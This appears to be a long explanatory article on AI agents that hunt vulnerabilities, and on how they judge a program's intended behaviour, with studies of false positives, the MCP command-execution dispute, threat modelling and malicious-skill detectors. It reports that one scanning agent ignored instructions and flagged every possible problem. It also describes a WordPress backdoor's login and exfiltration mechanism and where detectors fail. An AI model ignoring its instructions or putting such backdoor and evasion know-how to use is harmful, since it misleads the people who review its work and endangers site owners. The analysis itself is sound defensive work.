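Sometimes the missing fact is a number, such as how often a visitor should be allowed to send requests. The security company Theori had five AI models build 28 apps and then scanned them for vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (July 2026), the most common flaws, at 21% of findings, were those that let someone overload an app or run up its owner's bill. Many of the apps, for example, set no limit on requests.

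Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, said models still struggle with this kind of flaw because it requires understanding the whole system, including how many requests per second it should handle. Models also need to know the largest acceptable file upload, and often neither figure appears in the code.

An agent that read only a booking system's code would have no basis for choosing a limit on requests, because the same software could run at a clinic with one receptionist or on a site that sells concert tickets. Fifty booking requests a second would almost certainly be an attack on the clinic, but might be light traffic for the ticket site.

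### What counts as a vulnerability?

Official definitions of a vulnerability also depend on what software is meant to do. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) have applied since August 25, 2026. They define a vulnerability partly as something that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". An implicit policy can be one that nobody wrote down, such as a clinic's expectation that patients can't read each other's notes. Under VulDB's *Vulnerability*, the definition used by another database, somebody must be able to use a product in a way it isn't meant to be used, and do harm.

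An older version of the rules, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, on a page last updated in 2018, let the organisations that assign catalogue numbers choose between two tests: whether a mistake in the software violated its security policy, or whether the report demonstrated harm, such as running code. An agent with a working attack could pass the harm test without establishing what the software was meant to do. However, a report on WPIDE might also pass, even though WPIDE is designed to run code.

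Under the current rules, the maker's opinion matters but isn't always decisive. If a maker accepts that something is a vulnerability, the assigners should agree, but there is no matching rule for when a maker denies it. The organisation responsible for a product's catalogue numbers is often its maker. If that organisation refuses to number a publicly disclosed issue, or ignores the request for 72 hours, a more senior body has to decide. Assigners who still can't reach a clear decision after a serious effort should give the issue a number so that people can discuss it.

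Users' reasonable expectations also matter. Assigners should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if its effect on security would surprise people, but they may decide not to if it is well documented and widely known. Flooding a service with requests doesn't normally reveal a vulnerability, but a lack of common defences may be one, so the assigner has to judge whether Theori's missing limits qualify.

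Expectations also change, so software can become vulnerable without any change to its code. Programs once routinely sent data unencrypted, but the rules allow assigners to treat this as a vulnerability today.

Individual projects can be more precise. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns vulnerability numbers for software related to the Erlang programming language, places any function marked `@internal` outside the supported security boundary. An agent can read that mark in the code. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a connector between AI models and the company's program for storing secrets, and excludes weaknesses in the models. Explicit exclusions like these leave an agent much less to guess. They also let a maker declare an awkward problem out of scope, which is roughly what researchers accused Anthropic of doing in 2026.

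### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. Yu's team used an MCP connector to let its agent control Chrome. An application can start a connector as a program on the same computer and exchange text with it through standard input and output (STDIO). To start the connector, the application runs a command from its settings. If a stranger can change those settings, the application will run whatever command the stranger puts there.

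The security company OX Security published a report on this on April 15, 2026. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers began with GPT Researcher, an application that let users supply the command. The server ran any command they entered, even if it didn't start a connector. The user saw an error message, but only after the command had run.

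OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traces the behaviour to Anthropic's official development kits, which other companies build into their own products. It calls the behaviour a critical vulnerability at the core of the protocol and describes running commands on six live commercial platforms. The results on those six platforms are strong evidence that companies were making a dangerous mistake. The 150 million downloads in the title are weaker evidence, because they show how widely the software has spread, not how many copies accept commands from strangers.

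Anthropic replied that STDIO connectors were meant to work this way. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* reproduces a statement from OX's report in which Anthropic called the design "a secure default". According to ITPro, Anthropic also told OX that the behaviour wasn't a valid vulnerability because a user had to approve the change to the settings file. LangChain, which makes a widely used toolkit for building agents, answered that an application's author must check input from untrusted sources.

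The documentation supports the makers' account of what they intended. Cantina, a security firm, quotes a comment in the official Python kit that describes the setting as "The executable to run" to start the server. An agent that reported the launching code alone would have shown only that a documented feature works, much as it would have by reporting `run_command` in the backup library.

Anthropic's point about approval is less convincing as a general defence. It fits a code editor on a programmer's own computer, where the programmer can accept or reject each new connector, but OX found that an attack on one such editor, Windsurf, needed no click from the user. On a public website, the person entering the command may have no right to run anything on the server. The makers can still answer that the website's developer caused that problem by passing a stranger's text to code that runs commands.

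OX Security didn't dispute that developers could avoid the mistake, but argued that too many wouldn't. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers wrote, and tens of thousands of them couldn't each be expected to discover the danger alone. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* suggests two changes to the official kits. The kits could limit applications to a fixed list of commands, or require developers to switch on a setting that marks the unrestricted version as dangerous. Either change would reach the products built on the kits without each developer having to think of it.

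There is evidence for both sides. The Hacker News (2026) lists five earlier vulnerabilities with the same core cause, reported independently over the previous year, so this was clearly an easy mistake to make. One product, Flowise, had tried to restrict the commands it would accept, but OX got past the restriction. But SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, so a careful company could evidently use the protocol safely.

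Under the CVE Program's rules, if a shared feature can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number; otherwise, the feature gets a single number. MITRE's older rules made the same distinction. In the MCP case, the numbers went to individual products, including Windsurf and the model-access tool LiteLLM, which is consistent with the view that the protocol can be used securely. The rule doesn't address OX's main complaint, that Anthropic should have made the secure way to use the protocol the easy one.

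Anthropic kept the design and updated its guidance to advise caution with STDIO connectors. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now explains, in a section on these connectors, that the kits don't protect an application from a malicious connector it has started, because starting a program already lets that program run code. The protocol's next major revision came out in July. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, interprets the revision as moving more of the security work from the protocol to the developers who use it.

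The two sides disagreed about how much a toolkit should protect developers who use it carelessly, and Anthropic had the authority to decide that for its own toolkits. Another proof of concept would not have settled the disagreement, because both sides already agreed about what the code did.

### Would more training data help?

Help Net Security's May report on Yu's WordPress hunt said more training data would not resolve whether a feature is intended. That is true only in some cases, depending on why the answer is missing.

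| What the agent can't tell | Where the answer is | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the clinic refunds late cancellations, when it has a written policy | In the clinic's files | A copy of the policy |
| How many requests a service should handle | Perhaps in the owner's traffic records or hosting plan | Access to those records |
| Whether a page should check permissions, when similar pages do | In the neighbouring code | A comparison of the pages |
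| Whether a method is meant to run commands | Often in its documentation | Reading the documentation |
| Whether the clinic refunds late cancellations, when nobody has considered it | Nowhere | A decision by the clinic |
| Whether MCP's kits should make developers opt in to unrestricted commands | Nowhere, until the maintainers chose | A decision by the maintainers |

An agent cannot learn from general training what one clinic decided about refunds, so the May report is right to that extent. But if the refund policy is in the clinic's filing cabinet, the agent only lacks access to it, as it might lack a payment key. The receptionist can hand over the document, and the agent can compare it with the plugin without anyone having to exercise judgement.

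When an agent can work out the answer from documentation or similar code, better training probably helps. Barr and colleagues, writing in the mid-2010s, noted that deriving oracles from ordinary documents might seem impossible because natural language is ambiguous and documentation is often imprecise. Some researchers had therefore asked people to write requirements in a restricted form of English that a computer could process. Language models can read ordinary English, including the code comments, support pages and old bug reports that a hurried human reviewer might skip.

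Stöckli said that models are also especially good at finding inconsistencies in code, such as an access check that is missing in one place but present in similar ones. GitHub's agents record what most parts of a program are meant to do before they look for flaws. He said his team doesn't often throw those notes away, though it sometimes adds information from other sources.

This may matter most in large programs. Flaws that let users reach other people's data made up 11% of findings in Theori's small apps, but 28% in a larger content-management system that the models had rewritten from old code. Help Net Security's explanation was that when a rule must hold across hundreds of entry points, a few always fail to enforce it. But the hundreds that do enforce it also give an agent plenty of evidence of what the rule is.

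Models also learn general expectations from training. A model that has read about thousands of businesses will know that they don't normally refund the same payment twice, even if the booking plugin has no documentation. An outside security researcher relies on the same kind of knowledge. Someone at GitHub who reviews a stranger's library can't tell what the author intended any better than an agent can, so when people say a task needs "human judgement", sometimes it only needs more information.

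An agent can still infer the wrong rule. The booking plugin's list of free appointments might lack a permission check because the clinic wants everyone to see it. Sims, in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, notes that a check missing from one path may be harmless if another control protects it. Documentation goes out of date, and a developer who copies a mistake into every page leaves no inconsistency to find. Sims argues that a person with technical knowledge should make the final call on whether behaviour breaks an application's trust model. That may be a sensible precaution while agents make such errors, but people make them too, and agents could correct all of them with more evidence.

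More evidence wouldn't help if the clinic had never thought about late cancellations. Two clinics with the same plugin could reasonably choose different rules, and each pays for its own refunds. With further training, a model might predict very well what most clinics would choose, but that wouldn't authorise it to change this clinic's rule, and it wouldn't make the current behaviour a vulnerability.

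Only people with authority over the software's purpose can fill this gap. Yu's researchers could spend an hour confirming that the late refund works, but they would still have no right to say whether the clinic should offer it. The clinic's owner can set the refund policy, the plugin's developer can choose the default for everyone else, and a protocol's maintainers can say which attacks it is meant to withstand. Similarly, Wesie leaves line-by-line review to automated tools but wants people to drive threat models and product decisions.

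An agent can make the decision easier by turning its finding into a plain question. For the booking plugin, it could demonstrate that patients who cancel after the appointment get a full refund, estimate the cost, and ask whether the clinic wants this. If the owner writes the answer into the plugin's documentation, later agents can look it up.

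## How well do agents judge intent, and what helps them?

The best agents are now usually right about what code does, but reviewers still reject many of their findings because the behaviour was allowed, documented or too trivial to count as a vulnerability. Agents seem to do better when somebody has written down what the software is meant to protect, although most of the figures come from companies that build or use these tools.

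### A sweep of 19,000 connectors

One of the few large counts of these errors covers MCP connectors, which programmers call servers. Oliveira and Fiser examined more than 19,000 open-source connectors in *Hunt Them All*, a study for TrendAI, where Yu works.

An agent running Google's Gemini read the source code and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. The researchers looked at some of the reports and found that the agent had flagged every potential problem, despite instructions not to. They gave the same model a more critical prompt and asked it to remove unproven and invented findings, but just over 15,000 remained.

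The researchers then drew a random sample of 2,287 findings and passed them to a second agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. People reviewed all 438 and confirmed 93, which is 21% of those the second agent kept and 4% of the sample.

Oliveira and Fiser classed 56.4% of the 438, or about 247, as "context-irrelevant", meaning the agent had ignored what surrounded the suspicious code. For example, it reported SQL injections that would let an attacker write to a database, even though other parts of the program already permitted those writes. It also reported flaws in connectors that run on the user's own computer, where anyone able to attack the connector would already have more serious access.

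Another 5.3% of the findings were real but very unlikely to be exploited. The remaining 17% or so matches how often the agent ignored an instruction not to report MCP connectors for failing to check who is using them. The researchers gave that instruction because most MCP connectors don't check.

The reviewers also had to make judgements about trust. About 17% of the context-irrelevant findings involved running an attacker's code. An attacker who took over the service that relays messages to the AI model could send commands to a vulnerable connector and reach the user's private network. Whether the connector's flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on whether its users are supposed to trust the relay.

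The estimate of about 770 vulnerabilities in the whole collection looks unreliable. Oliveira and Fiser got it by applying the 4% to 19,000 repositories, but the 4% was a share of reported findings. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 findings gives about 610. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the second agent rejected.

The sweep is a poor guide to what the best agents can do in late 2026, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model, Google has since released much stronger versions of Gemini, and neither agent ran any attacks.

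### Attacks that worked but proved nothing

Agents that test their attacks can still misjudge what the software is meant to do. Bajaj and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to look for vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, after running a proof of concept for each against a local copy of the application.

A second group of agents then kept only the vulnerabilities that a remote attacker could control, which left about half. People checked those by reading the code, rerunning the attacks and sometimes patching the suspected flaw to see whether the attack stopped working. Yu's team needed 30 to 60 minutes per finding. At that rate, 100 reports would take 50 to 100 hours.

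Several findings were critical vulnerabilities, but many others were false positives. The researchers published no count, so their results can't be compared directly with TrendAI's. They did describe two of the mistakes.

In one case, an agent flagged an automated GitHub workflow that would reveal the AWS credentials of several critical applications, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's GitHub account could start it. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that defining the attacker more tightly and testing in an environment that mirrors the live one would prevent such errors.

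Even testing on a perfect copy of the live system would not catch the other mistake. Two users had each given an outside application access to their data, and the agent concluded that the first user could now reach the second user's data through it. But under the application's business rules, both users were supposed to have access to the same data. A test would show one user reading the other's records, as the agent predicted, but would not show that the rules allowed it.

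### Right about the code, wrong about the vulnerability

More recent models have produced far more findings for people to check. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to find vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to the project's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

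That rate is strong evidence that Claude rarely invents flaws, at least among the findings that reached reviewers. It is much weaker evidence that Claude judges intent well, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if the maintainer declines to fix it as outside the project's threat model. A report on WPIDE's code execution could therefore count as valid if a reviewer considered it a real bug.

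Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported another objection, from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. He found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the 7,349 in Anthropic's public ledger, and asked how the 94.2% rate accounted for them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the rate includes duplicates, which answers part of his question. Duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they aren't errors in judging intent.

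Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings for review, so the reviewed ones weren't a random sample. The other 31,590 candidates may contain a larger share of mistakes.

Severity ratings roughly indicate how well the model understands what an attacker would gain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same findings that way. Garrity suspected that a generic prompt might explain some of the gap.

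The outside firms also disagreed with the model about the severity of some findings. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as valid, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

In May, an analysis by Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's maintainers accepted one, as low severity, and called another "just a bug". The other three were fairly clear misjudgments of what curl is meant to do, because they described shortcomings already set out in its documentation for programmers.

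In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 more suspected vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg classed another 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three as not bugs at all. The last report mistook curl's safe behaviour for a flaw, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a vulnerability in only five (11%). Stenberg described the reports as high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

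The 11% needs context, because the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, and curl's maintainers had recently raised the bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. They accepted that the behaviour behind the 36 bugs was a mistake, but disagreed that it mattered for security.

GitHub's security researchers audited about 40 projects, most of them web applications with many users. According to GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, models from the GPT-5 series suggested 1,003 possible issues and then marked 139 as vulnerabilities. Removing duplicates left 91 for people to inspect.

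The researchers couldn't reproduce 20 of the 91 findings, rejected 52 as low severity and kept 19 to report. The 20 false positives had sound evidence behind them, but the agent had often missed something outside the code, such as a protection built into web browsers or one of several layers of login checks.

| Findings that people reviewed | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Real, but too minor or unlikely | Allowed, documented or out of scope | Wrong or not reproducible |
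|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI's sweep: 438 | 93 | About 23 | About 320 | Not counted separately |
| GitHub's audit: 91 | 19 | 52 | Not counted separately | 20 |
| curl in May: 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| curl in November: 45 | 5 | 36 | Up to 3 | At least 1 |

The rows can't show whether agents have improved, because the software, prompts and standards all differed. TrendAI's figure of about 320 is correct only if the findings left over from its other categories were the reports of missing login checks. But in both of curl's reviews and in GitHub's, plain mistakes about the code account for a minority of the rejections. Even a model that made no such mistakes would have left curl's maintainers with dozens of reports that they didn't consider vulnerabilities.

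### Deciding what to trust before the search

GitHub's agents build a threat model by dividing a project into components and recording what each is for, where outside input enters and what an ordinary user is allowed to do. For the booking plugin, they might record that patients can cancel their own appointments and that receptionists can cancel anyone's.

Next, a model uses those notes to suggest kinds of vulnerability each component might have. A fresh session then checks each suggestion against the code without assuming it is right. It has to describe a realistic attack, point to the exact lines involved and show that the attacker gains something the component wasn't meant to give them. The prompt also says it is fine to find nothing.

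In one case, an agent noticed that people with read-only access to a document could duplicate it and edit the copy. The permissions looked inconsistent, but the agent dismissed the finding because those people could have pasted the text into a new document anyway. TrendAI's agent had failed to check what was already possible when it reported database writes that the program allowed.

GitHub reported that its agents were usually good at judging what software is meant to do, even for programs designed to run other people's code. They struggled most with desktop applications, because it is often unclear whether a program should trust everything else running on the same computer.

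Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which an agent must name the attacker and the boundary the attack crosses before it can file a finding. This rules out reports that, for example, someone with permission to write to a database can write to it. A different model later searches the company's internal wiki, support tickets and configuration to judge whether the flaw matters on the live system.

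Human-written threat models can include decisions that aren't in the code. Before the Apache Software Foundation scanned 230 of its repositories with Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026, it invited its projects to describe what they trust by design, what they leave to whoever runs the software and what is out of scope. Committees responsible for more than 180 repositories took part. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, scans that used these descriptions cost about a fifth less, because the model did less work to rediscover documented decisions.

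Security tools at the design company Figma share a policy of 68 precedents. Engineers also labelled the agents' false positives by hand, using eight weeks of proposed code changes. tl;dr sec reported that this raised precision, the share of findings that are correct, from 15% to 80%. InfoQ (2026) reported that the code reviewer reached 80% within a month, and that a second review step improved detection of known bugs by about 30%.

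| Organisation | What it added | Reported effect | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figma | Hand-labelled false positives | Precision rose from 15% to 80% | One company's code and standards |
| Cloudflare | Better background information from the first stage | Rejections at the first check fell from 40% to 11% | An AI agent made most of those checks |
| Apache | Threat models that its security team had reviewed | Scans cost about a fifth less | It published no false-positive rate |
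| GitHub | An extra filter for low-severity findings | The filter removed about half of them | It also marked down a couple that GitHub had reported |

Figma's gain is the largest, and labelled examples plausibly help because each one shows the agent how Figma's engineers decided a similar case. But none of these organisations seems to have published a controlled test in which independent reviewers judged findings made with and without a threat model. Cloudflare's lower rejection rate could also mean that its checker became more lenient, although the share of findings it rates high quality rose from 35% to 58% over the same period.

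Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code*, a guide for its customers, says that misunderstanding which inputs a system trusts is the most common cause of false positives. One team told Anthropic that 90% of findings were exploitable on systems with a well-defined threat model. Another had a 40% false-positive rate on a large project. Every attack worked, but the project's developers rejected those findings because they didn't fit its threat model. Anthropic sells the models and chose which customers to quote, so the percentages deserve some caution, but the second team's experience closely resembles the Arizona State results.

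A threat model can also make an agent miss a real vulnerability. Suppose the booking plugin's threat model lists calendar entries as trusted because the receptionist links the calendar. An agent would then ignore a malicious script in an event title, even though a stranger might be able to add an event by sending the clinic an invitation. Apache Software Foundation staff guarded against such errors by checking that each threat model was correct and matched the code before using it.

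### Finding the rule in the code or its documentation

Where nobody has written a threat model, an agent can infer the intended rule by comparing similar parts of the program and looking for the kind of inconsistency Stöckli described. His team's first finding with this method was in Outline, a program for sharing documents. Adding a person to a document required permission to manage its users, but adding a group required only permission to edit the document. An editor could therefore add a group they belonged to, give it administrator rights and gain control of the document. The stricter check for individuals was good evidence that the developers hadn't meant to let editors do this, and Outline fixed the flaw within three days.

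Past fixes can also supply rules. One team described in Anthropic's guide had a model review hundreds of old security fixes and check whether each was complete and whether developers had applied it everywhere it was needed. The team found three exploitable flaws in an hour.

Documentation can supply a rule that the code lacks. Suppose the clinic's policy says patients who cancel late get half their fee back. An agent could turn that into an automatic check that refunds for a late cancellation never exceed half the fee. The check would catch the two late $30 refunds that a comparison with the original payment misses.

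Bajaj and colleagues consider agents promising for writing checks like this because they can adapt each one to a particular application. Agents could then cover many more business rules than people have time to write tests for. However, the researchers don't measure how often such checks are right. A check based on an outdated refund policy, for example, would flag correct refunds as errors.

Agents must also find the relevant document and give it enough weight. Curl's maintainers had documented the behaviour behind three of the five findings in May, but the analysis still called them vulnerabilities. An agent could reduce these errors by searching the documentation for each suspicious behaviour before reporting it, much as Cloudflare's second model searches the company wiki.

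### Asking the people who know

Some of the information an agent needs is only in people's heads. Anthropic recommends that the model first draft a threat model from the code, documents and past vulnerabilities, then interview somebody who knows the system. The interview questions come from the security specialist Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team is doing about it and whether it did a good job. Drafting first lets the person correct mistakes instead of explaining everything from the beginning.

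Asking once about the whole system also takes less work than asking about every finding. One automated email announced 45 suspected vulnerabilities in curl, and Stenberg spread the reports over several days to soften the impact on his team. Many of them raised a similar question about how unlikely or minor a flaw had to be for the project not to call it a vulnerability. A written answer with examples might have let the scanner file most of these as ordinary bugs.

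Agents that work for a company could ask questions as they go. When Cloudflare's agents need something they lack, such as a virtual machine or a live configuration file, they add it to a shared wishlist. Once a person supplies the item, the system reruns the task. By June, agents had written to the list 25,472 times across 128 repositories. Cloudflare describes the list as a way to request tools and files, but agents could also use it to ask questions, such as whether two users are meant to share data.

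Outside researchers have less access to the people who know what the software is meant to do, so they tend to filter more of the findings themselves. Stöckli's team checks every report by hand, drops most minor findings and sends the rest from its members' own accounts so that maintainers can ask questions. He told Help Net Security that he believes this contributes to the team's 95% fix rate. By contrast, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 (12%) of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had disclosed by early November, though many of those reports were recent, so maintainers had had less time to act on them.

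### Do people still have an edge in business logic?

HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said AI is less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse or an approval that they can bypass (Help Net Security, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO*). The code may not explain why a refund needs approval or who should be able to authorise a payment.

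In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 72% of responding researchers named business-logic flaws as their fastest-growing category of findings, and 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. HackerOne has an interest in this conclusion because its business depends on companies paying human researchers for such reports. Sprague called the evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive" and declined to predict how long the advantage would last.

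The survey can't separate people's abilities from those of their tools. In it, 85% of researchers said they were building their AI skills, so some of the growth in business-logic findings may come from agents. Researchers may also be turning to business-logic bugs because automated tools have made simpler bugs less profitable, whether or not people are much better at finding the complex ones.

There is good evidence that agents can find at least some flaws in business rules. GitHub's agents found that signed-in customers of WooCommerce, a popular online-shop plugin for WordPress, could view the names, addresses and phone numbers of people who had ordered as guests. They also found similar flaws in three other shopping programs, and these flaws had gone unnoticed for years.

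Even weaker agents found some permission flaws. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* tested both agents in 2025. Of Claude Code's 59 reports that a user could open somebody else's records, 13 (22%) were correct, compared with 2 of its 38 reports (5%) of SQL injection. Codex made only five reports of the first kind, and all were wrong.

GitHub concluded from its own audit that language models are particularly good at finding logic bugs, but one of its main figures for this comes from only 24 suggested business-logic issues. Its agents marked six of them (25%) as vulnerabilities, the highest rate for any named category. At the average rate of 14%, they would have marked three or four. The 25% is also from before people reviewed the findings, and GitHub didn't say how many of the six survived that review.

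The two sides are partly talking about different flaws. Most of GitHub's successes involved one user reaching another user's data or gaining extra permissions. Agents can often recognise those flaws from general knowledge or neighbouring code. Sprague's example is closer to a rule about which refunds need a manager's approval, which may not appear anywhere in the software.

Even there, people inside the business may have most of the advantage. The outside researchers who work through HackerOne may have less of it, although experience with other businesses might help them ask better questions. A fair test would give people and agents the same applications and documents, then ask the applications' owners to judge the results without knowing who produced them.

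## Can an agent tell a planted backdoor from a mistake or a real feature?

Suppose an agent finds a hidden way to log in to the booking plugin. Anyone who adds a certain 64-character string to the clinic's web address becomes an administrator, without a password or an SMS code. The agent tries it on its own copy and it works.

The proof of concept looks the same whatever the reason for this login. A developer may have written the login to save time while testing and forgotten to remove it. The plugin's maker may use it to help customers who are locked out. Or somebody may have planted it as a backdoor to break into clinics' websites.

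If the login is a forgotten testing aid, an update that deletes it is enough. If it is for support, the maker should tell its customers about it and let each clinic control its own access. If an attacker planted it, deleting it isn't enough, because the attacker may already have created accounts on clinics' sites. The attacker may also control the developer's account, so a warning sent to the developer could reach the attacker instead.

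### A backdoor found within two hours

Wordfence's autonomous agent, PRISM, searches WordPress plugins for many kinds of vulnerability and checks its findings by running a proof of concept. On July 28, 2026, someone added a hidden login to Advanced Responsive Video Embedder, a plugin with about 20,000 active installations. According to Wordfence (2026), the change went in at 8:42 a.m. US Eastern time and PRISM reported it at 10:33. By 10:43, Wordfence's staff had confirmed that a single web request could log a stranger in as an administrator. The WordPress.org plugin team closed the plugin for downloads at 11:09.

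The code left little doubt about its purpose. It was in a file named like an update checker, and it ran on every request before WordPress checked who the visitor was. The same fixed string worked on every site. The code picked an administrator at random, sent that person's username and the site's address to an outside server, and logged the visitor in.

It also skipped usernames that began with `wpsvc_`, `developer_`, `dev_` or `wp_update_`. Wordfence inferred that the attackers had already created administrator accounts with such names on some sites and wanted to avoid logging in to those accounts. A forgotten testing aid would have little reason to skip them.

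Besides the fixed string, the code accepted a token calculated from each site's own secret keys. A legitimate login link might work in roughly the same way, so an agent that found only this part would have had a much harder time deciding whether it was a backdoor.

Wordfence credits PRISM with identifying the code as a malicious backdoor but doesn't quote the agent's report, so it's unclear whether the agent considered innocent explanations. Wordfence's staff confirmed the attack and decided to notify WordPress.org instead of the developer. Wordfence's *200,000 WordPress Sites at Risk from Critical Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes an earlier login flaw that PRISM found in the Burst Statistics plugin in May, 15 days after it entered the code. By contrast, Wordfence treated that flaw as an ordinary vulnerability, and a patch followed.

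Neither PRISM nor the staff could tell from the July code who had added it. Wordfence thought an attacker had probably gained access to the developer's account. The plugin's author, Nicolas Jonas, confirmed in a support thread started by xberg that he had been hacked. He lives in Germany and had found activity from the United Arab Emirates on his GitHub account. He suspected a stolen login token but couldn't be sure.

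Another user in the thread had assumed the malicious code was "just junk added by vibe coding", meaning leftovers from letting an AI model write the plugin. That explanation will often be plausible as more developers publish code they haven't read closely.

### How often do detectors get it right?

Much of the recent research on detecting malicious code concerns agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that people download to teach an AI agent a new task. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. (These counts come from the paper's tables; its abstract gives a total of 1,147 skills.) Detectors that used a language model generally did better than those that relied on fixed rules.

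Two other studies tested detectors that don't use a language model. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the words in skills, then tested it on skills from sources that weren't in its training data. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) built a tool called Lily that runs two versions of a program on the same inputs. Lily records the operating system calls each version makes, such as those to open a file or a network connection. It raises an alarm only if the new version does something that the old one didn't and that is unusual for the new one.

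| Detector | What it examined | Malicious cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, with Qwen3.6 | Agent skills | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter, with GPT-5.4 | The same skills | 94.6% | 30.8% |
| skill-scanner, with Qwen3.6 | The same skills | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| Word classifier | Agent skills from unfamiliar sources | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| Lily | 13 backdoored and 432 safe code changes | 90% | 0.2% |
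| Lily | 50 backdoored and 50 safe releases | 83% | 4.3% |

Malicious software is rare, so most warnings can be wrong even when a detector is usually right, as in Dolan-Gavitt's example of a medical test. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If skill-vetter scanned that collection at its best rates, it would catch about 146 of the 157 and wrongly flag about 6,200 others, so about one warning in 43 would be correct.

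A detector is more practical when it is tuned to raise very few alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes one that checked 91,949 Python packages over 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms, few enough for a person to check each one.

Legitimate software often triggers an alarm because it does things that malware also does. The study by Yang and colleagues includes a skill called clawcall, which makes phone calls to book appointments for its user. A detector blocked it for sending an API key to an outside server, but the server belonged to the company that had issued the key, so the skill was only logging in. Access to credentials or local data accounted for 36% of the findings behind false alarms.

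*MalTool* (2026) found a similar pattern in tools for AI agents. Two of its authors inspected 200 real tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of them.

Telling a model to consider what the software is for can help a lot. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to make it check whether a sensitive operation served the skill's purpose. On 150 unseen harmless skills, GPT-5.4's false alarms fell from an average of 66 to 9, and it also missed fewer of the 150 malicious ones. With the new instructions, however, Qwen3.6 did slightly worse overall on a separate benchmark.

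The detectors that used language models also found the malicious part of some attacks and then dismissed it. One of them, AI-Infra-Guard, did this in most of its misses, for instance by treating the malicious part as outside its scope. Its verdicts also changed across three runs with the same model for about 64% of the skills in one collection of real examples.

Older models struggled most where the evidence was indirect. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, with various prompts and settings. The models caught most of the malicious packages, but in about half of the configurations more than half of the alarms were false. Only ten of the 103 files were malicious, so each miss lowered the detection rate by ten percentage points.

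In a larger test, the models had to name the specific signs of malice in 370 malicious packages. They missed 29% of the cases where a package ran system commands, but 88% of those where a package included harmless features as a decoy. To recognise a decoy, a model has to work out why the author included a feature that works as documented.

The monitoring company Datadog reports better results for a language-model tool that reviews proposed changes to Datadog's own code. The company reports a false-alarm rate of 0.03% and a balanced accuracy above 93.5% (the average of the success rates on malicious and safe changes). If the tool flagged almost no safe changes, it must have caught at least about 87% of the malicious ones. The false-alarm and accuracy figures are Datadog's own, from examples it selected.

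Datadog also says the tool has identified penetration tests and bug bounty activity as well as real attacks. A hired tester may write code identical to a criminal's, but with the company's permission.

### What counts as evidence of intent?

No single sign proves malice, because nearly every sign has innocent explanations. An agent can see some of the evidence in the code, but much of it is in release histories, account records or business dealings.

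| Evidence | Where to find it | Example | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | The code | A login function in a file named for update checks | Careless naming |
| Mismatch with the stated purpose | The code and the product description | A video plugin that logs strangers in | An undocumented support feature |
| Where data goes | The address is in the code, but its owner usually isn't | A username sent to an unknown server | Usage statistics or a licence check |
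| Who made the change | Account and login records | Activity from a country where the author doesn't live | Travel |
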